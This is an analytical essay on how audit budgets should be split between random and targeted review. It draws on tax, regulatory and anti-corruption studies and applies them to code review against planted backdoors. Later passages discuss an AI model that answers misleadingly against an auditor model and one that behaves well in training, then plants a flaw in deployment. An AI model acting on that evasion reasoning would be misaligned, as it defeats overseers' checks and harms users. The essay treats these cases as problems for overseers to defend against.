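*Beat the Machine* gives a similar calculation for accidental errors. If one web page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the system misses 5% of those pages, people would have to inspect about 20,000 random pages to find one that it missed. So random samples are good for measuring common errors, but finding rare ones calls for a deliberate search.

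### Random audits of US tax returns

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used random samples this way for years. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), a collaboration with the IRS, describes two kinds of audit. Targeted audits look for unpaid tax on returns that seem suspicious and usually focus on particular issues. Research audits examine about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year, almost line by line. The IRS samples some groups of taxpayers more heavily than others and weights the results to represent all taxpayers.

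The IRS also scores returns to help choose which to target, and it trains the scoring model on the random audits, not the targeted ones. This breaks the feedback loop, because an earlier decision to ignore some kind of return does not remove those returns from the training data.

The IRS uses the random audits to help estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, puts the gap at $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016 in *Tax Gap* (2024). Examiners miss some unpaid tax even in these audits, so the IRS adjusts for what they probably missed. According to GAO, the adjustment nearly doubles the estimate it applies to. Even with a good random sample, much of the answer can therefore depend on assumptions about what reviewers overlook.

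Deliberate evasion is even harder to measure. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) used simulations to estimate how much fraud costs the federal government each year, and the result was a wide range, from $116 billion to $304 billion.

Random audits are expensive and burden people who have done nothing wrong. Henderson and colleagues tested whether the IRS could get some of the same information from audits that also bring in money. They treated the taxpayers in past random audits as if they were the whole population. For each year, a program used results from earlier years to choose 600 returns from more than 10,000.

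| How the program chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Average error in the estimate | Spread of the estimates | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amount | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Mixed method | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

The mixed method sorts returns into groups with similar predicted amounts, gives groups with higher predictions a greater chance of selection, and chooses at random within each group. Every return's chance of selection is known, so the researchers could weight the results. The method found almost as much money as pure targeting, and its estimates of average underpayment were nearly right on average, but any one estimate could easily be a third too high or too low. The researchers could reduce this spread by giving every group a minimum chance of selection,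 at some cost in revenue.

Pure targeting produced estimates that varied less but were consistently wrong. Choosing about a tenth of the returns at random cut the average error from 16.4% to 6.1%.

Targeting still found the most money, so the feedback loop did not noticeably hurt collection. The researchers suggest that the targeting predictions were noisy enough to lead to audits of a fairly wide range of returns, and warn that this might not happen in a larger population. The program also started with two years of random audits. Because the test used old returns, taxpayers could not react to the new method by changing what they reported.

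Any such mixture depends on good records of how the selection works. GAO found that the IRS had piloted an AI method for selecting taxpayers without documenting key parts of it. Analysts cannot weight the results correctly unless they can reconstruct each return's chance of selection.

Random audits also use the same staff as targeted ones. Henderson and colleagues reported in 2022 that the IRS had been doing fewer of these research audits and was under pressure to cut them further. Since then the agency has lost about 27% of its examination and collection staff in a single year and started about 30% fewer audits of individuals, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026). With fewer examiners, each random audit is more likely to displace one that would have collected money.

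A software team would have much less data than the IRS. If it sampled ten simple changes a week and 1% were flawed, it would find about four flaws in a year. Four flaws are enough for a rough estimate of the flaw rate, but far too few to train a new triage rule.

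## The mathematics of random audits

When a team randomly samples simple changes to measure how many are flawed, every simple change has some chance of getting a deep review, and an adversary has to take that chance into account. The team can use game theory to calculate how much protection this provides and how to divide a fixed review budget when someone is trying to evade review. If the budget is small, random audits catch few one-off attacks, though they may still discourage some.

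### Committing before the adversary chooses

Das and colleagues model benefit fraud as an audit game. The overseer commits to a probability of auditing each kind of item, and the adversary sees these probabilities before picking the best target or giving up. Economists call this a Stackelberg game because one player commits to a strategy and the other responds.

The adversary knows how likely each change is to be reviewed, but not which changes will be drawn. A team can safely announce that it will review one in 90 simple changes, but if it also announced which ones, an adversary would attack through one of the others. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) similarly notes that a randomly drawn audit schedule creates no surprise if the auditor discloses it in advance.

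*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is cautious to assume the adversary knows the probabilities, because a policy that works against someone who knows it will probably work against someone who has learned only part of it. The paper lists several organisations that have used such games to plan patrols, including the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport. So randomised schedules are practical, although attacks on airports are too rare to show how many the schedules prevented.

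Moving first might seem like a disadvantage, but it usually helps the overseer. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse a game without commitment, in which one AI model answers questions and a second decides whether to audit each answer. Suppose that a misleading answer gains the first model 1 point, and that failing an audit leaves it 4 points worse off than passing. If it were always honest, the auditor would save effort by never auditing, and misleading answers would then pay. If it always misled, the auditor would always audit, and honesty would pay. The two are in balance only when both behave partly at random:

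audit rate = gain from misleading / points lost by failing an audit = 1/4

share of honest answers = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

If the auditor gains 5 points for a catch and loses 1 for each audit and another 1 for each false alarm, the share of honest answers is 4/6, and the other third are misleading. Doubling the loss from being caught to 8 points would halve the audit rate to 1/8 but leave the share of misleading answers at a third, because that share depends only on the auditor's payoffs. With the original loss of 4 points, an overseer who could commit to auditing slightly more than a quarter of the answers would make honesty always the better choice.

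*Audit the Auditors* (2026) finds a similar contrast in a model where a stakeholder checks an auditor's work. When the auditor already has strong reasons to be careful, a stakeholder who decides afterwards checks less, while one who commits in advance checks more and gets more effort from the auditor.

A commitment to random audits is hard to keep. If the audits deter everyone, they find nothing, and the overseer will be tempted to stop them. A software team that has found nothing in 300 random reviews would face the same temptation, and an adversary who noticed that the reviews had stopped could then attack.

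### The equalizing rule

Das and colleagues give a simple formula for how often to audit. Someone who makes a false claim receives a payment, *pay*, and loses a larger or equal amount, *pen*, if an audit catches them. (*Pen* includes giving the payment back.) If the chance of an audit is p, the cheater's average return, u, is:

u = pay − p × pen

Rearranging this gives the audit probability that holds the return at u:

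p = (pay − u) / pen

Suppose an honest claim returns 1, a false one returns 2, and the penalty for cheating is 4. The overseer needs an audit probability of (2 − 1)/4, or 25%, to make cheating worth no more than honesty. Cheating returns 1.2 on average if the probability is 20%, and 0.8 if it is 30%. At exactly 25%, cheating and honesty return the same amount, so a cautious overseer would audit slightly more often. Doubling the penalty to 8 would halve the necessary rate to 12.5%.

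If there are several kinds of claim, the overseer should set the audit probabilities so that a cheater expects the same return from every kind worth auditing. Suppose there are three kinds, with 100 claims of each, and a cheater gains 10, 6 or 2 depending on the kind. The penalty is always 10, and the overseer can do 50 audits.

| How the overseer uses 50 audits | Return on a false claim paying 10 | Return on a false claim paying 6 | Return on a false claim paying 2 |
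|---|---|---|---|
| All on the claims paying 10 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Evenly across all claims | 8.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| 45 on claims paying 10 and 5 on claims paying 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 |

The last policy is the best of the three, because a cheater who picks the most profitable claim gets only 5.5. Das and colleagues compare the method for finding it to pouring water. The overseer raises the audit rate on the most tempting claims until they are only as tempting as the next kind, then raises the rate on both, and so on until the budget runs out. If every false claim brings the same gain and carries the same penalty, the result is a uniform random audit.

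In this example, the overseer never audits the claims paying 2, since cheating on them is already less attractive. The model therefore doesn't justify a minimum sampling rate for every item. The case for one depends on factors outside the model, such as the need to measure flaws and the chance that the overseer has misjudged what a cheater could gain.

A small budget creates another problem, because false claims lower the audit rate. Suppose that, in the earlier example where an honest claim pays 1 and a false one pays 2, 500 of 1,000 people honestly qualify for the larger payment. The overseer has 200 audits to spread over the people who claim it. If nobody lies, the audit rate is 40%, which is enough to keep everyone honest, but if everyone claims the larger payment, the rate falls to 20% and lying pays. Either situation can persist, and with 250 audits or fewer the overseer cannot rule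 out the one where everyone claims the larger payment.

### The best split for the software team

The same reasoning shows how the team with 1,000 changes a week should divide its deep reviews if it cares only about a planted flaw. Let x be the share of the 100 complex changes that get a deep review, and y the share of the 900 simple ones. With 100 deep reviews to spend:

100x + 900y = 100, so y = (1 − x)/9

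A light check catches 10% of flaws and a deep review catches 80%. If a complex change gets a deep review with probability x, a simple change gets one with probability y, and the rest get a light check, then a flaw escapes with probability 0.9 − 0.7x in a complex change and 0.9 − 0.7y in a simple one. The adversary will choose whichever form does more harm on average, so the team wants to choose x and y to make the larger of the two average harms as small as possible.

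If both forms would do equal harm, the team should give them equal chances of escape, so x = y = 10%. This is the random selection considered earlier, and no other division of the reviews does better against this adversary. But a planted flaw still escapes 83% of the time, compared with 90% when the team reviews only complex changes.

Now suppose that a complex flaw would do 10 units of harm and a simple one only 4, because the need for disguise limits what the adversary can build. The team should make the expected harm equal:

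10 × (0.9 − 0.7x) = 4 × (0.9 − 0.7y)

Substituting (1 − x)/9 for y gives:

9 − 7x = 3.6 − 2.8(1 − x)/9

7.311x = 5.711

So x is about 78%, and y is about 2.4%. The team deeply reviews about 78 complex changes and 22 simple ones.

| Deep reviews | Expected harm from a complex flaw | Expected harm from a simple flaw | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex changes only | 2.00 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| 10% of both kinds | 8.30 | 3.32 | 8.30 |
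| 78% of complex and 2.4% of simple | 3.53 | 3.53 | 3.53 |

Compared with reviewing only complex changes, the best split reduces the worst case by only 2%, while uniform random review more than doubles the worst case. If 20% of complex changes and 1% of simple ones contain accidental flaws, as assumed earlier, moving 22 deep reviews to simple changes would let about three more accidental flaws through each week. The small reduction in risk doesn't justify this unless planted flaws are fairly common or extremely harmful.

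The gain is small because there are so many simple changes. Even if the team used all 100 deep reviews on them, it would cover only one in nine, and a flaw planted in a simple change would still escape 82% of the time. Cutting the chance of escape to 50% for both kinds of change would take 571 deep reviews a week. Randomly assigning a small number of deep reviews may therefore do little against a single attack.

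The calculation also assumes that every reviewer can review every change. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) adds the restriction that each auditor can examine only some targets. Suppose 20 changes a week touch encryption code and only one engineer understands it. If that engineer can do five deep reviews a week, the average review rate for those changes cannot exceed 25%, however much time everyone else has. The team could not carry out a policy that requires 80%, even if its total hours appeared to cover that many reviews.

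### The square-root rule

A different problem arises when an overseer has a good idea of who or what is suspicious and keeps sampling until the culprit turns up. The overseer must then decide how much extra attention to give the suspicious cases. In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, Press shows that checking people in proportion to suspicion takes just as many checks on average as ignoring suspicion altogether. Under proportional checking, someone nine times as likely to be guilty gets nine times as many checks.

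Suppose there is one culprit, and pᵢ is the probability that it is person i. Each check picks person i with probability qᵢ, regardless of who has already been checked. If person i is guilty, it takes 1/qᵢ checks on average to reach them, so the overall average is:

expected checks = sum of pᵢ/qᵢ

The overseer wants to make this as small as possible, given that the qᵢ add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one person to another makes no difference, which means that pᵢ/qᵢ² is the same for everyone. So qᵢ has to be proportional to the square root of pᵢ, and someone nine times as suspicious should get three times as many checks. The minimum is:

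expected checks = (sum of √pᵢ)²

Suppose one of the team's 1,000 changes contains a planted flaw. Assume the flaw is equally likely to be in the complex group or the simple group, and that checking the flawed change always reveals it. Each of the 100 complex changes then has a 1 in 200 chance of containing the flaw, and each of the 900 simple ones has a 1 in 1,800 chance.

| Sampling method | Share of checks on complex changes | Expected checks if the flaw is complex | Expected checks if the flaw is simple | Average |
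|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to suspicion | 50% | 200 | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| Square root | 25% | 400 | 1,200 | 800 |

Sampling in proportion to suspicion finds a complex flaw quickly but wastes many checks re-examining harmless complex changes. Press adds in ASIS's *Traditional Profiling Ineffective, Study Says* that concentrating on the highest profiles can "provide sanctuary" for a terrorist who doesn't fit them.

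The rule depends heavily on reviewers not remembering what they have already checked. That assumption is reasonable at an airport where officers don't know whom their colleagues searched last month, but a software team can easily record which changes it has reviewed. If it checked each change once, starting with the complex ones, it would need only about 300 checks on average. Press acknowledges that keeping such a record would be more efficient, and offers the square-root rule for cases where practical or moral reasons rule it out.

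It also assumes that the suspicions are accurate and that the culprit doesn't react to the rule. An adversary who knew the rule would choose a simple change, which would take 1,200 checks to find, compared with 1,000 under uniform sampling. The rule is therefore better than uniform sampling only when the culprit can't choose how suspicious to appear. Press also doubts that a profile could reliably identify people more than about ten times as likely as average to be terrorists. Even people ten times as likely should get only about three times as many checks as average.

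Press extends the rule to cases where a check may fail to recognise the culprit. If a check of person i succeeds with probability sᵢ, the best qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ/sᵢ, so people who are harder to recognise get more checks. If reviewers always recognised a complex flaw but recognised a simple one only a quarter of the time, each complex change should get 1.5 times as many checks as a simple one, instead of three times. People often do the opposite and look hardest where problems are easiest to see.

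### Alerts at the back of the queue

Many overseers sort their work into a fixed order of priority and start at the top, rather than setting audit probabilities. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, staff open patients' records about 1.8 million times on a working day, and software raises more than 30,000 alerts about possible misuse, such as an employee looking up a neighbour. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens when auditors have time to check only some of these alerts.

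With a fixed order, each type of alert gets whatever time is left after the types above it. If auditors can inspect ten alerts and the first two types produce ten between them, they never reach the third. Someone who knows the order can choose a violation that raises only a low-priority alert, and will escape inspection whenever higher-priority alerts take up all the auditors' time.

Yan and colleagues propose two changes: a limit on the time spent on each type, and a random choice of order. In one of their test cases, auditors can inspect ten alerts a day across four types, and the more a violation is worth to the attacker, the higher the type's number. The best policy limits each type to three inspections and chooses among four orders, two starting with type 1 and two with type 4. Here is roughly how it compares with always inspecting the most valuable types first, if each type produces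 its average number of alerts:

| Alert type | Average alerts a day | Attacker's gain if undetected | Share inspected in a fixed order | Share inspected under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3.4 | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 5 | 3.7 | 40% | 52% |
| 3 | 4 | 4.0 | 100% | 55% |
| 4 | 4 | 4.3 | 100% | 55% |

Both policies use all ten inspections. In the fixed order, an attacker can raise a type 1 alert with no risk and gain the full 3.4, minus 0.4 for carrying out the attack. Under the best policy, every type is risky and the penalty for getting caught is 4, so an attacker loses about 0.7 on average whichever type they choose. The shares are nearly equal but slightly larger for the more valuable targets, as the equalizing rule suggests.

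Randomizing helps the auditors much more than it helped the software team, mainly because they can inspect about half of all alerts, whereas the team can deeply review only a tenth of its changes. With 30,000 alerts a day at Vanderbilt, the share auditors can inspect in practice may be closer to a tenth.

Yan and colleagues also tested their method on 28 days of Vanderbilt's access logs, where it did better than several simpler policies. But they simulated the attackers and set the gains and penalties to values they acknowledge were ad hoc. The test shows how the policy performs if attackers behave as the model predicts, not whether employees would respond that way.

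Code reviewers who work through a queue sorted by apparent complexity may have the same problem. They might plan to read the simple changes carefully after the complex ones, but run out of time every week. Limiting the time for complex changes, or starting with the simple ones on randomly chosen days, would give every change some chance of a deep review.

### Where the theory came from

The theory of random audits began in economics. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) traces it to a 1979 paper by Townsend about loans in which the lender must pay to verify the borrower's earnings. In *Samurai Accountant*, Border and Sobel (1987) studied how to collect money from someone whose wealth the collector can discover only through a costly audit. Their examples range from a tax office to bandits demanding tribute from a village.

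Border and Sobel found that the most efficient schemes generally audit at random. An audit only has to be likely enough to make lying unprofitable, and auditing more often than that wastes money. Audits become less likely as reported wealth rises, because people lie by claiming to be poor. Similarly, the overseer of a code base should worry most about code that looks the way a dishonest author would want theirs to look.

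More surprisingly, people whom an audit finds to be honest should get some of their money back, so honest people would welcome an audit. This refund policy lets the collector demand more from everyone at the start, which makes it less attractive for a rich person to copy a poorer person's report. Border and Sobel mention parallel work by Mookherjee and Png on taxpayers who dislike risk, where random audits with rewards for honesty are again optimal under quite general conditions.

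Random audits are not always best, however. Border and Sobel note that an earlier model, in which everyone who paid tax paid the same amount, led to non-random audits. Their own model assumes that an audit always reveals the truth, which is far from true of code review.

If penalties could be unlimited, an overseer could audit one item in a million and threaten a punishment so severe that nobody would take the risk. Border and Sobel rule this out by assuming that the collector cannot take more than a person owns, and they point out that courts would not allow managers to torture their staff. Blocki and colleagues instead assume that punishment also hurts the overseer, since employees who live in fear of it may do worse work. Another reason to limit penalties is that a reviewer may mistake an honest error for sabotage.

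Later models add a limit on the number of audits or a longer relationship. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study someone who distributes money or goods and can audit only a limited number of recipients. The best scheme combines targeted random audits with changes to how much people receive. In *Optimal auditing and insurance in a dynamic model of tax compliance*, the tax office audits people only after they have reported a low income for a long time. This makes sense in that model because everyone starts out poor, and the longer someone reports a low income, the more likely it is that their income has risen. The same rule would be dangerous for code, because an author's first change could contain the backdoor.

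### Detection and deterrence

An audit can protect an overseer by detecting a flaw or by deterring someone from planting it. Repetition makes detection much more likely. If each attempt has an independent chance p of discovery, the chance of catching at least one of k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Under random selection, the team has a 17% chance of catching a planted flaw. Someone who plants ten would have an 84% chance of being caught at least once, compared with 65% if the team reviewed only complex changes and all ten flaws were in simple ones. Random audits therefore work well against a fraudster who submits false claims every month. But the attempts may not be independent. If reviewers cannot recognise a certain kind of flaw, they will probably miss the tenth example as well as the first.

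If an adversary needs only one backdoor, the team has a single 17% chance of catching it before it takes effect. Later audits may find the flaw if it stays in the code unused, but an attack that steals a secret key on the first day cannot be undone.

Deterrence can work even against a single attempt, because the adversary considers the risk beforehand. By the equalizing rule, an attack stops being worthwhile when *pen* is at least *pay* divided by the chance of being caught. If that chance is 10%, the adversary must stand to lose ten times what they would gain from the flaw, but if it is 17%, about six times is enough. The seven extra percentage points barely change how often a flaw escapes, but they reduce the penalty needed for deterrence by about 40%. This helps only if the adversary fears the penalty, and a spy who plans to leave the country may not. Reviewers must also recognise the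 flaw as deliberate, because a programmer who can pass it off as a mistake may lose almost nothing.

Long relationships make penalties more effective, since someone who expects years of future work has more to lose. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) models a company that runs AI models for customers and puts down a deposit, which it loses if an audit catches it cheating. In one example, responding to suspicious signs cut the audit rate needed for a company with a clean record from 37% to 14.5%. With a stronger response, the required rate fell to zero. Dropping random audits would be risky for code review, because a well-planted flaw may give no suspicious signs.

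The penalty for an AI system is less clear. A human programmer can lose a job or go to prison, and knows this in advance. Agarwal and colleagues treat the penalty as a training update, which changes the model's internal settings to make it less likely to repeat what it did. They use "incentive" to mean only that training makes some behaviour more likely, and don't assume that the model thinks about rewards.

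The deterrence calculation can still apply during training. Agarwal and colleagues tested a more elaborate version of their game with a small general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-7B, adjusting the rewards during training. Their method reduced the model's confident wrong answers to programming problems by up to 52% compared with the best alternative they tried. This suggests that audits during training can change a model's behavior, but the wrong answers were not deliberate sabotage.

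Training also takes many attempts to work, and each update comes only after an attempt has been made. If a model behaves well throughout training and plants its first flaw in real use, there is nothing to penalise until then, and by that time the damage may already be done. Threatening to retrain or replace the model would deter it only if it understood the threat and cared about the outcome, and we can't assume either. Kim and colleagues avoid this question by applying audit games mainly to the people and institutions around a model. A company can lose a deposit or a contract, which gives it a reason to check its models' work whether or not the models care about penalties.

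## Random, targeted and mixed review in practice

Game theory can help an overseer decide how often to audit at random, but it can't predict how people will respond or how much an experienced inspector's knowledge improves on random selection. Governments have tested both in field experiments on factories, taxpayers and local officials. Inspectors usually found more violations when they chose their own targets than when targets were chosen at random. But some local officials stole less once they knew an audit had become more likely, and a count of detected cases doesn't include that benefit.

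### Inspectors against chance

The industrial pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chooses which plants to inspect. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report an experiment in which the regulator doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. According to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes, recently retired staff carried out the extra visits, and the average rose from about two visits per plant a year to four.

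The plants with extra inspections complied only slightly better than the others. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose. When the regulator decided where to go, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could get ten visits. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the regulator's chosen inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

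That figure comes from a simulation, because no group of plants got extra inspections at the regulator's discretion. The researchers also concluded that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, so even targeting based on poor information beat random selection by a wide margin. However, a programmer can often make a change look simple, while a plant can't easily change its size or industry to look clean.

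Tax inspectors in Senegal also chose cases better than an algorithm did. Until 2017 they picked every firm they audited. The tax office then let a risk-scoring algorithm choose about half of the cases by comparing each firm's tax declarations with customs records, government payments and the declarations of similar firms. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, found that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits the algorithm chose than the ones they chose themselves, and that the algorithm's audits detected 47% less evasion. A more sophisticated machine-learning method would have detected only moderately more evasion than the algorithm did.

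A preliminary version, *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022), also covers a small group of firms that the researchers chose at random. In 2019, 57% of the audits that inspectors chose and began ended with a demand for more tax, compared with 31% for both the algorithm's choices and the random ones.

The algorithm did no better than random selection in this comparison, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Random selection applied only to desk audits, in which one inspector works through a firm's records at the office, while the algorithm's and inspectors' cases also included long visits to firms' premises. Among desk audits alone, after adjusting for the tax office, the year and the type of business, the algorithm's cases were about 8 percentage points less likely than the inspectors' to end in a demand, and the random ones about 15 points less likely.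 These figures are rough because inspectors began only 119 random audits over three years and the data were incomplete.

Inspectors may also have tried less hard on cases they hadn't picked. Their spreadsheets labelled both the algorithm's cases and the random ones "New methods", so they couldn't tell those two apart but knew they had chosen neither. A software reviewer who is randomly assigned a two-line change for deep review, and thinks the exercise is silly, may likewise review it only superficially.

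The inspectors' method also had a weakness, because they almost never audited firms that declared sales below 16 million CFA francs (about €25,000) a year. The algorithm treated unusually low sales as a warning sign and gave the firms with the very lowest declarations nearly a 10% chance of selection. The party being checked has some control over declared sales, as it does over apparent complexity. Some of the firms the inspectors ignored were no doubt tiny, but a larger firm that hid most of its sales would have looked the same.

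### What a higher chance of audit changes

The Gujarat and Senegal studies mainly compare ways of choosing whom to check. Two other trials changed the chance of an audit and measured whether officials behaved better.

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with public money. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of such projects. In a randomly chosen group of villages, officials learned before buying any materials that auditors would certainly come. After the villagers built the roads, engineers dug samples to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel each road contained, and surveyors asked about local prices and wages. Olken then compared what each road had actually cost with what the village claimed to have spent.

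The certainty of an audit reduced the missing share of spending from 27.7% to 19.2%, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*. (J-PAL is a network of researchers who run trials of anti-poverty policies.) This happened even though prosecutions were rare and many people considered the audit agency itself corrupt. Auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, so officials at least risked public embarrassment.

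Almost a fifth of the money still went missing where an audit was certain. Most of the auditors' findings concerned procedures and would not have proved theft. Officials also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which Olken takes as a sign that one kind of corruption may have partly replaced another.

The increase in audit risk was smaller in Brazil, and closer to what most overseers could manage. Brazil's federal audit agency chooses municipalities by public lottery, using the same machinery as a popular national lottery, and broadcasts the results on television. This makes it hard to rig the draw or quietly stop auditing. In 2009 the agency put 120 municipalities into a special group and wrote to their mayors that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised each municipality's annual risk of an audit from about 5% to 25%.

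Litschig and Zamboni (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, compared those 30 with audited municipalities that had faced the normal audit risk. The higher risk cut the share of purchases with evidence of corruption by about 15 percentage points, and the share of audited money involved by about 10. Most of the reduction came from purchases in which officials had some freedom to choose the supplier. Corruption in open auctions was lower to begin with and did not change.

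The threat had no measurable effect on public health clinics, where patients complained of absent doctors and closed clinics. Litschig and Zamboni suggest that clinic staff had less to fear, because the worst penalty they faced was losing their job, while corrupt purchasing could also lead to fines and prison. Purchases also leave documents behind, whereas a nurse can deny that the clinic was closed. Payments to poor families didn't improve either, apparently because the people running that scheme already mostly followed its rules.

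A planted flaw in code falls somewhere between these cases. As with a purchase, the team's records show exactly what changed and who changed it, but an author who can call the flaw a mistake may have as little to fear as the clinic staff. The Brazilian trial also doesn't rule out that officials moved corruption to money the federal auditors didn't examine, or waited until the risk of an audit fell again.

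An actual audit can have a lasting effect. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016) found 8% less corruption in Brazilian municipalities previously audited at random, and later legal action was 20% more likely there. In their model, most of the improvement comes from officials' greater fear of consequences other than losing an election.

A software team can't tell from any of these results what to expect from a very low audit rate. An official notices when the rate rises from 5% to 25%, or from 4% to certainty, but a programmer who learns that one small change in 90 will be read closely may barely think about it.

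### After someone passes an audit

*Behavioral responses to taxpayer audits* (Gemmell and Ratto, 2012) compared randomly audited British taxpayers with unaudited ones. In later years, audited taxpayers whom the tax office had found noncompliant complied more, but those it had found compliant complied less.

Gemmell and Ratto argue that an audit gives taxpayers information. An honest taxpayer who passes may conclude that the tax office won't be back for a while, whereas one who hid income and passed has learned that the examiner couldn't find it. The second case is more worrying for code review, because an attacker whose planted flaw gets through a deep review learns that the disguise works.

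Norway's tax office avoided most of this problem by checking people without telling them. *Compliance effects of risk-based tax audits* (Løyland, Raaum and colleagues, 2019) studied about 310,000 people who had claimed large tax deductions in 2013. The office did desk audits of 15,000 of them, chosen at random, and found that about a fifth had claimed something they shouldn't have. Most of those whose claims were in order never learned they had been audited.

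The audited group's claimed deductions fell, relative to the unaudited group's, by an average of more than 2,000 kroner in each of the next two years and just over 1,000 in each of the two after that. The extra tax from those later years exceeded the amount recovered by the audits themselves. The effect was larger for people with higher risk scores, which favours targeting. But after counting the later years, Løyland and colleagues concluded that the office had set its risk threshold far too high, and that auditing more people below it would have paid for itself.

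The quality of the check may matter as much as its timing. In *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) compared about 17,000 self-employed Americans whose 2014 returns the IRS had audited against similar people whose returns it had not audited.

| Type of audit | When it began | Change in the tax people reported later |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | Before they filed the next return | Up 42% over two years |
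| Face to face | After they filed the next return | Up 21% |
| By mail | Before they filed the next return | Down 3% in the first year and 6% in the second |
| By mail | After they filed the next return | Up 26% in the first year |

An average face-to-face audit costs $6,418 and a mail audit $564, so the IRS could do about 11 by mail for the price of one in person. Many people seem not to take mail audits seriously. In an earlier survey, most people who'd had one said they had never been audited. This can't be the whole explanation, because late mail audits worked well, and Beer and colleagues say the reason for the difference is unclear. The IRS did not choose the audited taxpayers at random, so the results depend on how well the researchers matched them with unaudited ones.

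The British and Norwegian results suggest that a software team should announce that it reviews some changes at random, and at what rate, but not tell authors which of their changes passed a random review. Honest programmers would lose some useful reassurance, but an adversary couldn't use the results to learn whether the team can detect a planted flaw.

Norway also used the findings from its random audits to train the risk model that chose whom to audit in 2014. *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning* (Lacoste and Farooq, 2025) similarly builds a targeting rule from years in which Pakistan assigned income-tax audits completely at random. However, the Norwegian sample contained more than 2,000 corrected returns, and a software team's random reviews would find far fewer flaws than that.

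### Ten random reviews a week

The simplest way to protect simple-looking work is to set a minimum sampling rate for it. Suppose the software team moves 10 of its 100 weekly deep reviews from complex changes to simple ones chosen at random. Each of the 900 simple changes then has a 1 in 90 chance of a deep review.

The drop in accidental flaws caught is fairly small. Each week the team now catches 14.6 of the 20 in complex changes, down from 16, and still catches about one of the 9 in simple changes. Its total falls from 16.9 to 15.6 a week, so it misses about 69 more a year.

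To see the benefit, imagine an author who plants a flaw in one simple change every week and always gets it past the light check. The lottery picks that change one time in 90, and a deep review then exposes the flaw 80% of the time, so the author runs a risk of about 0.9% a week. Over a year:

chance of catching the author = 1 − (1 − 0.0089)^52 = 37%

Without the random reviews, the chance would be zero. But an author who needs only one flaw faces the 0.9% risk once, so the random reviews are very unlikely to stop them.

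The 37% depends heavily on the assumption that the light check never catches a flaw. If it had an independent 10% chance of catching each one, as in the earlier versions of the example, the team would catch such a persistent author more than 99% of the time without any random reviews. Random reviews are therefore most useful against flaws that a light check can't find, and those may be hard to find in a deep review as well. If a deep review exposed only 40% of them, the chance of catching the author within a year would fall to 21%.

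With random reviews, the team misses 69 accidental flaws a year that it would otherwise catch, and on average those reviews directly catch less than half of one planted flaw. Judged by these counts alone, random review is a poor choice. But a flaw that looks deliberate would lead the team to examine everything else its author had written, which could expose dozens more. Random reviews also help the team measure ordinary flaws, even if nobody on it is dishonest.

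### Using possible harm to place the reviews

The team can get more from the same ten reviews if it knows which code is dangerous. Suppose again that 60 of the 900 simple changes touch protected code, such as the login and payment systems. The table assumes that a planted flaw is in a simple change and always passes the light check.

| How the team uses its 100 deep reviews | Accidental flaws caught a week | Chance of catching one planted flaw in protected code | Chance of catching one elsewhere |
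|---|---|---|---|
| All on complex changes | 16.9 | 0% | 0% |
| 90 on complex changes, 10 on any simple ones | 15.6 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 90 on complex changes, 8 on protected simple ones, 2 on other simple ones | 15.6 | 10.7% | 0.2% |

Under the last policy, a one-off attack on protected code is about 12 times as likely to fail as under the plain lottery, and the team catches no fewer accidental flaws if protected code has the same accident rate as the rest. Someone who attacked protected code every week would almost certainly be caught within a year. By the equalizing rule, the team should put all ten reviews on protected code if the other code isn't worth attacking. It keeps two for the rest in case its list of protected code is wrong.

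An 11% risk of being caught may still not deter an attacker. Raising it to 80% would take deep reviews of all 60 changes, and, as before, the team would then miss about eight accidental flaws a week that it would otherwise catch.

Another approach is to accept that some flaws will get through and limit the damage an unreviewed item can do. A company can restrict what the code has permission to touch. It can also release an unread change to only 1% of its customers on the first day. If the company has 100,000 customers and the change crashes the program for everyone who receives it, the crash affects only 1,000 of them, provided somebody notices that day. RADAR's daily caps on automated changes work on the same principle.

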